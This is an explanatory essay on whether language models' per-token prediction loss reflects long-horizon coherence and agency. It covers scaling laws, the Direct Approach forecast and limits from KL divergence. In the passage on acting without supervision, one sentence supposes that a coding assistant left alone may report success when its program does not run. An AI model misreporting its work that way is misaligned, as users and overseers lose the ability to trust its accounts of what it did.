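# Whether Per-Token Prediction Loss Captures Long-Horizon Coherence and Agency

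## What the loss measures and what long-horizon agency requires

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on a large body of existing text, adjusting its parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The loss is the model's average error on this task, and it falls predictably as developers use more computation ("compute") for training. Developers also run these models as agents, which act through tools such as a command line or web browser, receive the result and act again, sometimes for thousands of steps. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from a falling loss about an agent's ability to finish long tasks.

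Forecasts of advanced AI depend on whether loss tracks long-horizon coherence and agency. If it does, a forecaster can extend the loss curve to estimate how much compute a capable agent would need. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried roughly this in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, with a method known as the Direct Approach. If it does not, loss can keep falling while agents stay unreliable, or agents can improve while loss stays flat.

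### Next-token prediction and its loss

Suppose a text continues with three particular tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the loss is the mean of the errors:

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.9) / 3 = (0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.34 nats per token

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural; with base 2, the same loss is 0.49 bits. Only the probability of the true token enters the sum, so it doesn't matter how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 1.41, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

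Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.36, the probability that the model assigns to the whole three-token passage. The negative logarithm of 0.36, divided by three, is again 0.34. So the average per-token loss on a passage is also the negative logarithm of the whole passage's probability, divided by the number of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) follows the usual practice of averaging the loss over all the tokens in a context, though it sometimes reports the loss at particular positions.

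In this example, 0.8 is the probability of the second token *given the true first token*. But the model gave the true first token a probability of only 0.5. If it had been generating the text itself, it would have written a different first token half the time, and the 0.8 and 0.9 don't measure what it would have written after that. Training and scoring a model this way, with the true preceding text always supplied, is called teacher forcing. It is usually compared to an exam in several parts, where the teacher marks each part and gives the pupil the correct answer before the next part begins.

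When people use a model, it adds each token it produces to the text and predicts the next one from the result, whereas in teacher-forced training it predicts each token from the preceding reference text. Such a run is called a rollout, and for an agent the text also includes whatever the environment sends back. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) define teacher forcing and this kind of generation separately and complain that critics and defenders of next-token prediction keep confusing the two. The mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how it can lead to a cascade of errors.

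Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a model's training task does not settle what goes on inside it. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay also cites researchers at Anthropic who studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that Claude represents the position in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare quantities. This is a good reason not to infer that a system trained on a short-sighted task must be short-sighted too, but it is not evidence that the system can plan.

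### Scaling laws and the reducible part of the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the resources that went into training. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited data and training steps. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while E stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

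E is there because text is not fully determined by what precedes it. Go back to the first token in the example, which got a probability of 0.5. If the writer could just as well have gone the other way, then 0.5 was the right answer, and the 0.69 nats it cost (two thirds of the total) are no fault of the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor exactly with the loss of the best possible predictor. Whatever lies above the floor is the reducible loss. In symbols, with p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, both averaged over contexts:

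loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected logarithm of the ratio p/q, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. The expectation is taken over p, the distribution of real text, so the divergence weights the model's mistakes by how often their contexts occur in what people wrote, not in the model's own rollouts. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020) interprets the reducible loss as this divergence and finds that it follows smooth power laws in several kinds of data.

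Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model size and amount of data, the formula (with exponents to four decimal places) predicts a loss of about 1.92 nats per token, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Only about 0.23 nats account for every difference between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor, including any difference in planning that affects the loss.

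Nobody knows the floor very well. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to data from the original experiments and got E = 1.82. That puts a model with a loss of 1.92 0.10 nats above the floor, less than half of the earlier figure. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, used recent web text and measured loss per byte, which allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. They estimated the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334, and called this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

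*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a loss floor near zero using a scaling law with a different form from Chinchilla's, which gives a large floor. The paper's theoretical argument is that almost every sufficiently long prefix in a finite dataset occurs only once, so its continuation is fully determined. That seems right for a fixed dataset, but it is less clear that the argument applies to text that hasn't been written yet, where the same opening could continue in several ways.

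Extrapolating loss to larger scales is a further problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for parameter values that fit the data at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. At larger scales, the resulting curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread comes from the standard search stopping short of the best fit, but they show on synthetic data that near-optimal fits can diverge just as badly. A forecast that predicts loss from compute and then agency from loss is therefore shaky even in its first step.

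### Base models and post-training

The loss in these laws is that of a base model, which has only been pretrained on general text. The assistants and agents that people use have also gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions, demonstrations and rewards. A comparison of "the loss" with an agent's performance may therefore use measurements from different stages of a model's development.

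The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), a study that tests base models as agents, describes five stages in the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. The first stage uses general text, and the second uses a higher-quality mixture that includes questions, answers and instructions. From the third stage on, the data include material resembling trajectories (records of agents' thoughts, actions and observations), and the context length grows from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. A base model trained this way has already been trained to predict what agents do. Its loss on web pages and its loss on trajectories are different measurements, and a fall in one need not bring a fall in the other.

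### What long-horizon agency requires

A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, distinguishes the number of steps from the amount of text a model can attend to at once and from whether information persists between steps or sessions. An agent can complete a very long task with a short context if the software around it keeps summarising the work so far. Everything in a model's context can still be lost when the session ends, however large the context is.

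Agency over a long horizon involves at least three abilities, and an evaluator can test each of them separately.

*Sustaining a multi-step plan* means choosing early actions for the sake of later ones and still following the plan, or a sensible revision of it, hundreds of steps on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents built on 2025 models by lengthening tasks without changing their type. On tasks in a simulated physical setting, the success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 0.926 at the shortest length to 0.407, 0.259 and finally 0.074. This drop does not show that the agents lost the plan, since small unrelated slips would also produce it, so human experts and language models sorted the failed runs into seven categories. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) studies planning by controlling the training data. One experiment tests whether a model trained on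 many examples of single skills, but few long trajectories, can combine the skills into a long plan.

*Recovering from one's own errors* means noticing that an earlier step was wrong and repairing the damage. An evaluator could plant a mistake in an agent's history, such as a deleted file or a misread number, and watch whether the agent finds it. An excellent planner might still fail this test by building on the wrong number. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), developers increasingly tune models on records that include intermediate checks and corrected failures, so that the model learns to "plan, act, verify, and recover".

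*Acting without supervision* means that nobody gives the agent its next instruction, tells it that a command failed or confirms that the job is finished. The agent has to work these things out itself, including when to stop and when to ask. The natural test is to run the same tasks with and without a human checking in. A coding assistant that fixes every bug its user points out may, when left alone, report success when the program does not run.

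That last case also shows why coherent text and success in an environment need separate measurements. Text is coherent when its later parts fit its earlier parts, and a reader can judge that from the page. Success depends on the state of something outside the text, such as whether the program runs or the database still holds the right records. An agent can write a clear, consistent log while corrupting the database, or reach a correct result with a log that rambles and contradicts itself. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it reflects success only to the extent that success and failure show up in that text. They show up more in some kinds of data, such as code next to its test results, than in others.

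### Three separate questions

People who ask whether loss captures agency can mean at least three things.

They may be asking whether a *perfect* predictor would have the abilities. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Bachmann and Nagarajan explain that a model with exactly the right next-token probabilities, run on its own output, would therefore produce whole sequences exactly as often as they occur in the data, including any that took foresight to write. No real model has exactly the right probabilities. The result also covers only the distribution the data came from, so it doesn't establish what a perfect predictor would do in a situation that its data never contained.

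The question may instead be whether a *small remaining error* guarantees the abilities, which is closer to the situation of real models. Bachmann and Nagarajan illustrate the standard worry with a calculation. If each token has a 0.01 chance of error, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is about 0.86. This assumes that there is only one right answer and that any wrong token makes the answer wrong. They also note that a model could have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out, in which case checking the output and backtracking might still recover the plan. How much a small error matters therefore depends on where it occurs and whether it can be corrected.

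Finally, they may want to know whether loss *ranks real models* correctly, so that of two models, the one with the lower loss is usually the better agent. This has to be measured, and the answer is largely independent of the answers to the other two questions. Loss could rank models well even if no achievable loss made any of them reliable. It could also rank them badly even though a perfect predictor would have every ability on the list, because today's models also differ in their training data and post-training. The answer may depend on which models are compared. A family of base models trained with one recipe is much easier to rank than a dozen commercial agents. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged in 2023 that nobody had yet tested their method empirically, and suggested comparing loss with benchmark results as a next step.

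## The argument that low loss implies long coherent behaviour

The case for reading long-horizon ability off the loss treats a language model as a mimic of human writers. If the loss is low enough, the argument goes, the mimicry will hold up for as long as a task lasts, and a good enough mimic of a competent worker is itself a competent worker. Spelled out, this needs five premises:

1. Loss scores whole sequences as well as single tokens.
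2. The lower the loss, the more text a judge must read to tell the model from a human.
3. A model that a judge can't tell from a human for the length of a task is at least as good at the task as the human.
4. The human text contains the behaviour that the forecaster wants.
5. Loss keeps falling with compute as the scaling laws predict.

Only the first is a theorem. The last is shaky for a reason unrelated to agency, which is that different curves fit today's training runs equally well but diverge at larger scales. Most of the dispute is about the other three.

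### From single tokens to whole sequences

People sometimes object that a model trained on the next token only ever looks one token ahead, so its loss can't reflect anything longer. This is wrong, and the chain rule shows why. Write P for the human distribution over whole texts and Q for the model's. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum over positions t:

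ln [P(x) / Q(x)] = Σ ln [p(xₜ | earlier tokens) / q(xₜ | earlier tokens)]

Now average over human texts. The left side becomes KL(P ‖ Q), the divergence between whole sequences. Each term on the right becomes the excess (or reducible) loss at one position. For a text of n tokens:

KL(P ‖ Q) = n × (average excess loss per token)

Excess loss per token adds up exactly over a passage. A model whose loss is 0.01 nats per token above the minimum is 10 nats from the human distribution over 1,000 tokens, so it typically gives a human passage of that length about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less probability than the human distribution does.

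Long-range structure therefore affects the loss. If a program defines a function on its first page and calls it on its thirtieth, a model that fails to use the definition has a higher loss at the call, provided the definition is still in its context. But one poorly predicted token among ten thousand barely changes the mean, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) hypothesizes that averaging over tokens obscures the signal about later performance.

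### How long a judge needs

The Direct Approach of Barnett and Besiroglu converts excess loss into a length of text. They imagine a judge who receives samples one at a time from either a human or the model and has to decide which one is producing them. The average number of samples the judge needs is the model's *k-performance*. In their chess example, a sample is a move. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify the machine, and nearly all games end before that, the machine probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

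For text, start with an ideal judge who knows both distributions exactly. The judge begins at even odds, and each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities for that token. On a logarithmic scale, each token adds or subtracts some evidence. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the judge stops when the running total reaches ln 9 = 2.20 nats in either direction. Nine times out of ten the judge will be right, which makes the average total at stopping, counted towards the truth,

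0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

When the text is human, the average evidence per token is exactly the excess loss. So

k ≈ 1.76 / (excess loss per token)

At 0.01 nats of excess loss, the ideal judge needs about 176 tokens, or one paragraph, to catch the model. Halving the excess loss doubles that length. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, interprets the same result to mean that training a model to lower its loss trains it to last longer before a judge catches it.

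Human judges are worse than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu add a *slowdown factor*. A judge with a slowdown of 50 updates only one fiftieth as much on each token as an ideal judge would, and needs 8,800 tokens at the same loss. They point out that the average is the same if the judge notices only a fiftieth of the evidence but weighs that part correctly.

### From a length of text to an amount of compute

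A forecast based on this argument requires estimates of how slow human judges are and how large k must be before a model could transform the economy. Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and averaged the answers. The 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the required k. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives the slowdown a median of 53.1, from an internal poll, and calls it perhaps the most subjective parameter of all.

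These ranges look tolerable until one works out the excess loss they allow, which is 1.76 times the slowdown divided by k:

| Slowdown | Required k (tokens) | Excess loss allowed (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 289 | 3,129 | 0.16 |
| 53 | 21,000 | 0.0044 |
| 9.85 | 141,714 | 0.00012 |

Chinchilla's loss is 0.23 nats above the floor on the original scaling law and about 0.15 on the corrected fit, which changes the other parameters as well as the floor. On the corrected fit, Chinchilla just meets the threshold in the most lenient row, though nobody thinks it was transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu noticed this problem because their distribution put some probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used. They then shifted the distribution upwards, but admitted they had found no principled way to do so.

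The spread in compute is very wide because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the Chinchilla law, reducible loss shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.154, so a model needs about 90 times the compute to stay coherent for twice as long. If slowdown and k vary independently, the middle 70% of the resulting distribution covers about 14 orders of magnitude of compute. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised an earlier forecast for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude.

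In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* changed the inputs to Epoch's interactive model one at a time. The model's median date for transformative AI was then 2033. Raising the required k tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming confidently that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it from 2033 to 2076. In a separate version of the model, replacing the original Chinchilla law with the corrected one cut the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute).

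Liu tried to measure the slowdown instead of polling for it. In an online game in 2023, players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a bot. They were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. An ideal judge facing a model of GPT-4's estimated training compute should get 0.14 nats per token, so the slowdown is between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because the bots were a mixture of systems whose losses were not public, and a chatbot post-trained and prompted to pass as human does not sample from the distribution its pretraining loss describes. Still, it is the only estimate here that rests on human judgements of actual bots, and it falls near the bottom of Epoch's range. At the median k, lowering the slowdown from 53 to 10 multiplies the compute requirement by about 50,000.

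With a slowdown of 10, Liu calculated that GPT-4 would survive for about 150 words, and that a model able to survive for a whole scientific paper would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. Epoch used the same equations to forecast transformative AI within a decade or so, but they can also be used to argue that scaling alone won't produce it. Most of the difference between these conclusions comes from a single poorly known number.

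Barnett and Besiroglu described their result as a soft upper bound and, in 2023, as untested. It is an upper bound because imitation is a demanding way to become competent. A Go program, for example, can play superbly without playing like a human. The bound is soft because it holds only if the other assumptions do. In the discussion of *a compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a forecast that draws on this distribution, its author gave a personal estimate centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, well below the bound. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggested testing the method without transformative AI, by using it to predict the compute needed for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing the predictions with the compute those games actually took.

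### Where the premises are weak

The judge's calculation assumes independent samples, but the tokens in a text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu instead model language as *stationary*, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading, and *ergodic*, meaning that one sufficiently long text displays the statistics of all texts. Under these assumptions, the Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem guarantees that evidence builds up at a steady average rate. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that real language satisfies neither condition. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere found the assumption respectable but wondered whether it fails for texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

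Stationarity creates a more basic problem for long-horizon coherence, because it rules out in advance the failure that a forecaster wants to detect. Suppose developers measure an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token on passages of 2,000 tokens. A model could write faultless passages of that length and become incoherent at 20,000 tokens, once it no longer keeps track of its early commitments. The measured rate would be right for short passages and much too low for long ones. The chain rule would still hold, because it needs neither assumption, but the forecaster would be multiplying the number of tokens by the wrong rate.

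**A constant slowdown.** Sempere objected that judges who know they are slow could correct for it, and suggested that people also make errors, sometimes reading evidence for the model as evidence for the human. If those errors are random, they act much like a slowdown. A judge who misreads a random 49% of the evidence behaves, on average, like one with a slowdown of 50. If the errors are systematic, the judge may never reach the right answer. Someone who takes fluent, well-organised prose as a sign of a human author grows more confident in the wrong answer with every page, so the model's k-performance goes to infinity even though the model has learned nothing.

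Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to test whether the factor is constant. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and calibration. The experimenters would then compare them with the ideal judge on several kinds of text. Liu pointed out that nobody can compute what the ideal judge would do, because nobody knows the true human probability of a phrase that appears nowhere in the corpus. Liu suggested having people tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are available.

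**Indistinguishability implies competence.** This claim is most believable when the judge is strong, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and tools. A judge who can compile the program or rerun the experiment will catch a model whose work only looks right. But such a judge is close to ideal, and for an ideal judge the median k of 21,000 tokens requires an excess loss of about 0.00008 nats. The loss the forecast requires is only feasible to reach with a slow judge, who by assumption misses nearly all the differences between the model and a human. The argument then depends on the missed differences being harmless. Some are, like a slight preference for one synonym over another, but a wrong sign in line 400 of a program is also easy to miss and can make the program's output wrong.

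The argument assumes that the text contains the behaviour that produced it. A scientific paper leaves out the abandoned experiments, the week lost to a faulty instrument and the decision to drop the first hypothesis. A model could match published papers very closely by learning what results usually look like, without learning how to get them. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest that one might use the length of a paper to set k, but that length doesn't measure the months of work behind the paper. The quality of the writers matters too. The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) observed in *larger language models may disappoint you* that a good predictor of internet text has to reproduce people's mistakes "right on cue", so much of its job is working out which abilities not to show.

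The scaling laws provide no evidence about long coherent behaviour. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that they relate a model's size and the amount of data to its loss on one fixed kind of pretraining text, while the industry has moved on to scaling other things, including reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. Convergence Analysis raised the milder doubt that nobody had shown that a law fitted to internet text also holds for scientific text, let alone for running a laboratory.

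### Human text and the model's own text

The step from loss to k also uses the wrong KL divergence. Loss measures KL(human ‖ model), an average over human text, but a judge reading the model's output collects evidence at the rate KL(model ‖ human), an average over model text. Barnett and Besiroglu derive a stopping time for each case, but a scaling law gives only the divergence averaged over human text. Liu makes the substitution explicitly, describing the missing quantity as the human's loss at imitating the machine and assuming that it is about equal to the ordinary loss when the two are close.

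A model's divergence from human writing can be much larger when measured on the model's own text than on human text. Suppose a model matches human writing perfectly, except that at each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing something that a human would write there one time in a million. These odd continuations hardly ever occur in human text, so the model's loss there rises by only 0.001 nats per token, because it has moved a thousandth of its probability away from the sensible continuations. In the model's own text, the odd continuations occur about once every thousand tokens, and each adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats to the divergence. Every other token subtracts about 0.001 nats, so the average is 0.0059 nats per token, about six times the figure for human text. If humans never wrote the odd continuations, the divergence on the model's own text would be infinite, while the figure for human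 text would hardly change.

Putting the larger figure into the formula for k gives about 300 tokens, compared with 1,770 from the loss. Following the ideal judge token by token gives the true answer, about 890. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that evidence arrives in small steps and that the judge stops right at the threshold, whereas in this case no evidence arrives for pages and then one token decides the matter. Sempere made this objection in general terms, citing image models that produced convincing pictures and occasionally an impossible hand.

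So the mismatch needn't shorten the detection time very much. What it does to behaviour is more serious. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an absurdity at each token has a better than 99% chance of at least one within 5,000 tokens, and its loss is only 0.001 nats from perfect. In prose an absurdity is an embarrassment, while for an agent with access to a database it could end the task. (What happens after the first slip is a matter of exposure bias.)

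nost described something like this pattern in GPT-3, after reading tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes. One GPT-3 sample begins as a nearly verbatim encyclopedia entry on a Harry Potter film. Then the plot summary has Dumbledore killed and, a little later, alive in the hospital wing, and the whole thing ends as a cheerful film review. In nost's account, larger models went on for longer before a collapse, but the collapses were just as bad when they came. This was a reader's impression of models that are now very old. It does show how average quality can improve steadily while the worst moments stay the same.

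### What a small loss guarantees

One can ask for less than a forecast and simply want a guarantee: given this loss, how different can the model's behaviour be from a human's? Pinsker's inequality gives an answer. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any single event, and

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

The event can be anything that depends on the whole text, such as "the program compiles" or "the plan on page one is carried out by page thirty". Total variation is symmetric, so a limit computed from human text also applies to the model's own rollouts. If the divergence over a whole sequence is 0.02 nats, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 between human text and the model's text. If humans complete a task 90% of the time, the model would complete it at least 80% of the time. For a small enough loss, the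 premises about judges and slowdowns are therefore unnecessary, and the direction of the divergence doesn't matter.

The bound is useful over long passages only if the excess loss per token is very small. At 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 0.02 nats after two tokens, which permits a gap of 0.1. The permitted gap is 0.5 after 50 tokens and 1 after 200. Since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1, the bound gives no information from 200 tokens onward. A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, never quite reaches 1, but it permits a gap of 0.93 at 200 tokens and 0.997 at 500. To hold the gap to 0.1 over 10,000 tokens, a model would need an excess loss of two millionths of a nat per token. Chinchilla's is at least 70,000 times that. Nobody could confirm that a model had reached that level, because the two estimates of the loss floor from the same experiments differ by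 0.13 nats.

When the bound is empty, the loss is compatible with failure, but the model may still succeed. Suppose two models both have an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, or 2 nats over 200 tokens. The first model's excess is spread over trivial choices, such as writing "however" slightly more often than people do. A well-informed judge could identify this model within a few pages, but its programs run as often as human ones. The second model is perfect except at one decisive token in every 200, where a human would be certain of the right token and the model gives it a probability of only 0.135 (e⁻²). Most of its programs fail. Because the two models have the same loss, the k-performance formula assigns them the same length.

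Researchers studying behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions, have derived related limits on how much an imitator's errors can grow as tasks get longer.

### Whether the last fractions of a bit are the deepest

If mathematics can't guarantee much at achievable losses, the argument needs some other reason to expect that the last reductions in a real model's loss come from improvements in the abilities that matter for long coherent behaviour. The best-known attempt to give one is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote in response to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020.

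Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains get smaller but reflect more impressive abilities. In a sentence of about 70 characters about a woman named Janelle who likes ice cream, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit compared with a model that knows which is right. Averaged over the sentence, the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the error at once. Calling someone alive and then dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, by Gwern's estimate. Humans achieve about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that the remaining gap of more than 0.4 bits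 must reflect what models have yet to learn about causality, common sense, other people's motives and how to build an essay towards its conclusion. Gwern compares this to human lives, in which almost everyone walks down stairs equally well but a single bad decision among millions can land a person in jail.

If each deep ability lowers the loss by only about a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, a model would have to acquire them all to reach the loss floor, but it could have a very low loss and still lack several of them. A token is about 4.5 characters, so a ten-thousandth of a bit per character is roughly 0.0003 nats per token. A model only 0.01 nats above the floor could therefore still have about thirty separate failings of the alive-then-dead kind.

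Gwern recognised part of this and listed several doubts. The thesis felt "too much like a magic trick", like algorithms that are provably universal but would need a computer larger than the universe. There might not be enough text in existence to teach the subtle abilities, or a model might spend all its capacity on absorbing more facts. Gwern's answer was that GPT-3 had worked, cutting GPT-2's loss by about half and gaining striking new abilities. That comparison seems to mix units, because the GPT-2 figure (3.3) is in bits and the GPT-3 figure (1.73) comes from a formula in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.3, so the reduction was nearer a quarter, and even that comparison is loose because the two figures come from different text. If anything, the correction helps Gwern's case, because a smaller drop in loss came with the same new abilities. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*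 similarly suggests that minor reductions in loss may be disproportionately valuable.

nost accepted most of the argument. Loss would keep falling, perhaps all the way to the floor, and a model that had learned every pattern in human text would have a large share of all human abilities. The disagreement was over speed. Most of what people mean by general intelligence might be locked in a final sliver of loss so thin that ordinary test sets couldn't distinguish it from sampling noise, and then the slope of the curve today says nothing about when the abilities will arrive. nost also doubted that GPT-3 was evidence to the contrary. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper it did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, after developers had trained BERT-Large on examples of each task. Either prompting had badly understated what GPT-3 could do or the extra scale had bought little,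 and nobody knew which.

Some of nost's post has held up poorly, and nost had already withdrawn part of it before publication. The draft claimed that abilities always improve gradually with scale, but an added note mentions early results from a large collection of tests on which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't now looks wrong, although today's systems have also had a great deal of post-training, so they are poor evidence of what a lower pretraining loss would have achieved by itself. The point about the sliver still holds, because it concerns where the abilities lie on the curve, and general progress doesn't settle that.

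In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues give a rival account of the order in which models learn things. They propose that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which models learn in order of how often they help predict the data. If these frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss, a prediction they checked on toy datasets. On this account, the last things a model learns are the rarest, which need not be the deepest, and would include the birthplaces of minor officials as well as the finer points of strategy. Keeping track of a plan is useful in nearly every long text, so a model might learn it fairly early. Published writing hardly ever shows someone recovering from their own mistaken command 900 steps earlier, so a model would learn to do that late or never.

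More recently, according to the blogger Goedecke, Gwern has argued that current models generalise worse than humans because they have not "grokked" their core domains. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, and its training loss falls to zero. After much more training, it learns the underlying rule and suddenly handles new cases. Its training loss is the same before and after, so only a test on unseen data would show the change.

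### Another way to price long tasks

Before the Direct Approach, the most influential forecast of this kind was Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, from 2020, which anchored its estimates of compute to the human brain and other biological quantities. Cotra's treatment of long tasks rests on the *effective horizon length*: how much experience, measured in seconds of the model's subjective time, it takes on average to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Roughly,

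training compute = (compute per subjective second) × (horizon length in seconds) × (number of pieces of feedback needed)

A next-token predictor gets feedback at every token, so its horizon is about a second. If a developer can only judge a model by the outcome of an eight-hour working day, the horizon is 28,800 seconds. Training a model of the same size then takes 28,800 times as much compute, because the model has to run that much longer before each piece of feedback.

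In the Direct Approach, the model gets feedback on every token, however long the text, but longer texts require more compute because the model has to imitate human writing more exactly. Compute grows much faster with length than in Cotra's estimate, where a tenfold longer horizon takes ten times the compute for a model of fixed size. For Barnett and Besiroglu, a tenfold larger k requires a tenfold smaller excess loss, which takes about three million times the compute given the exponents in the Chinchilla law. Much of that compute goes to matching human writers in ways irrelevant to the task, which is another reason to treat the result as an upper bound.

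The Direct Approach and Cotra's formula rest their calculations on different assumptions about how a model learns to carry out a plan. The Direct Approach assumes that finished human work already contains the necessary information, spread thinly over its tokens, and that a sufficiently accurate predictor has to learn it. Cotra's formula assumes that the model learns from outcomes, which take a long time to arrive for some tasks. Cotra did not claim to know how far training on quick feedback would carry over to slow tasks, and she spread her probability over short, medium and long horizons.

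## How averaging over tokens hides those that decide a task

If the information in finished work is spread as thinly as the Direct Approach assumes, the tokens that decide a task may hardly affect the average loss. Suppose an agent's run is 10,000 tokens long and ten of them decide whether it succeeds, such as the name of the file to delete or the sign in a formula. Model A gives each decisive token a probability of 0.9, model B gives each one 0.5, and the two models are identical on the other 9,990 tokens. Their losses differ by

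10 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.0006 nats per token

but A gets all ten right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and B only 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). On the original Chinchilla law, a developer could gain 0.0006 nats at Chinchilla's scale with less than 2% more training compute, so B could match A's loss without getting better at any decisive token. (Gwern's character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later involves the same arithmetic.)

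The example assumes that no other token would work at the ten positions, and that no later token can repair a wrong one. Without the first assumption, the ranking of the models can reverse. Suppose the ten choices are names for new functions, and B gives a probability of 0.5 to the name in the recorded run and 0.45 to another name that would work just as well. B then makes an acceptable choice 95% of the time and makes ten acceptable choices in 60% of runs, compared with 35% for A, but its loss is unchanged. So even a developer who could measure loss on the decisive tokens alone might choose the wrong model.

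### Why nearby text dominates the loss

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict from the few before them. A model's loss on a closing bracket or the second half of a long word may be a few hundredths of a nat. Other tokens, such as the surname of a newly introduced character, are not determined by anything earlier in the text. The loss on each of these can be several nats, and much of that is irreducible. Another 10,000 tokens of context would not help the model predict either kind. It would help with the surname when the character returns many chapters later, but such tokens are rare.

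A plan can also lower the average loss only so far. In expectation, knowing a plan can't reduce the total loss by more nats than the plan contains. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.92 nats per token, a 50-token plan contains about 96 nats. Spread over 10,000 tokens of work, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, however much the work depends on the plan. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), a study of how models use long contexts, cites a general theorem of this kind by Sharan and colleagues. If a text's past and future share a bounded amount of information, increasingly long contexts can improve average prediction only marginally.

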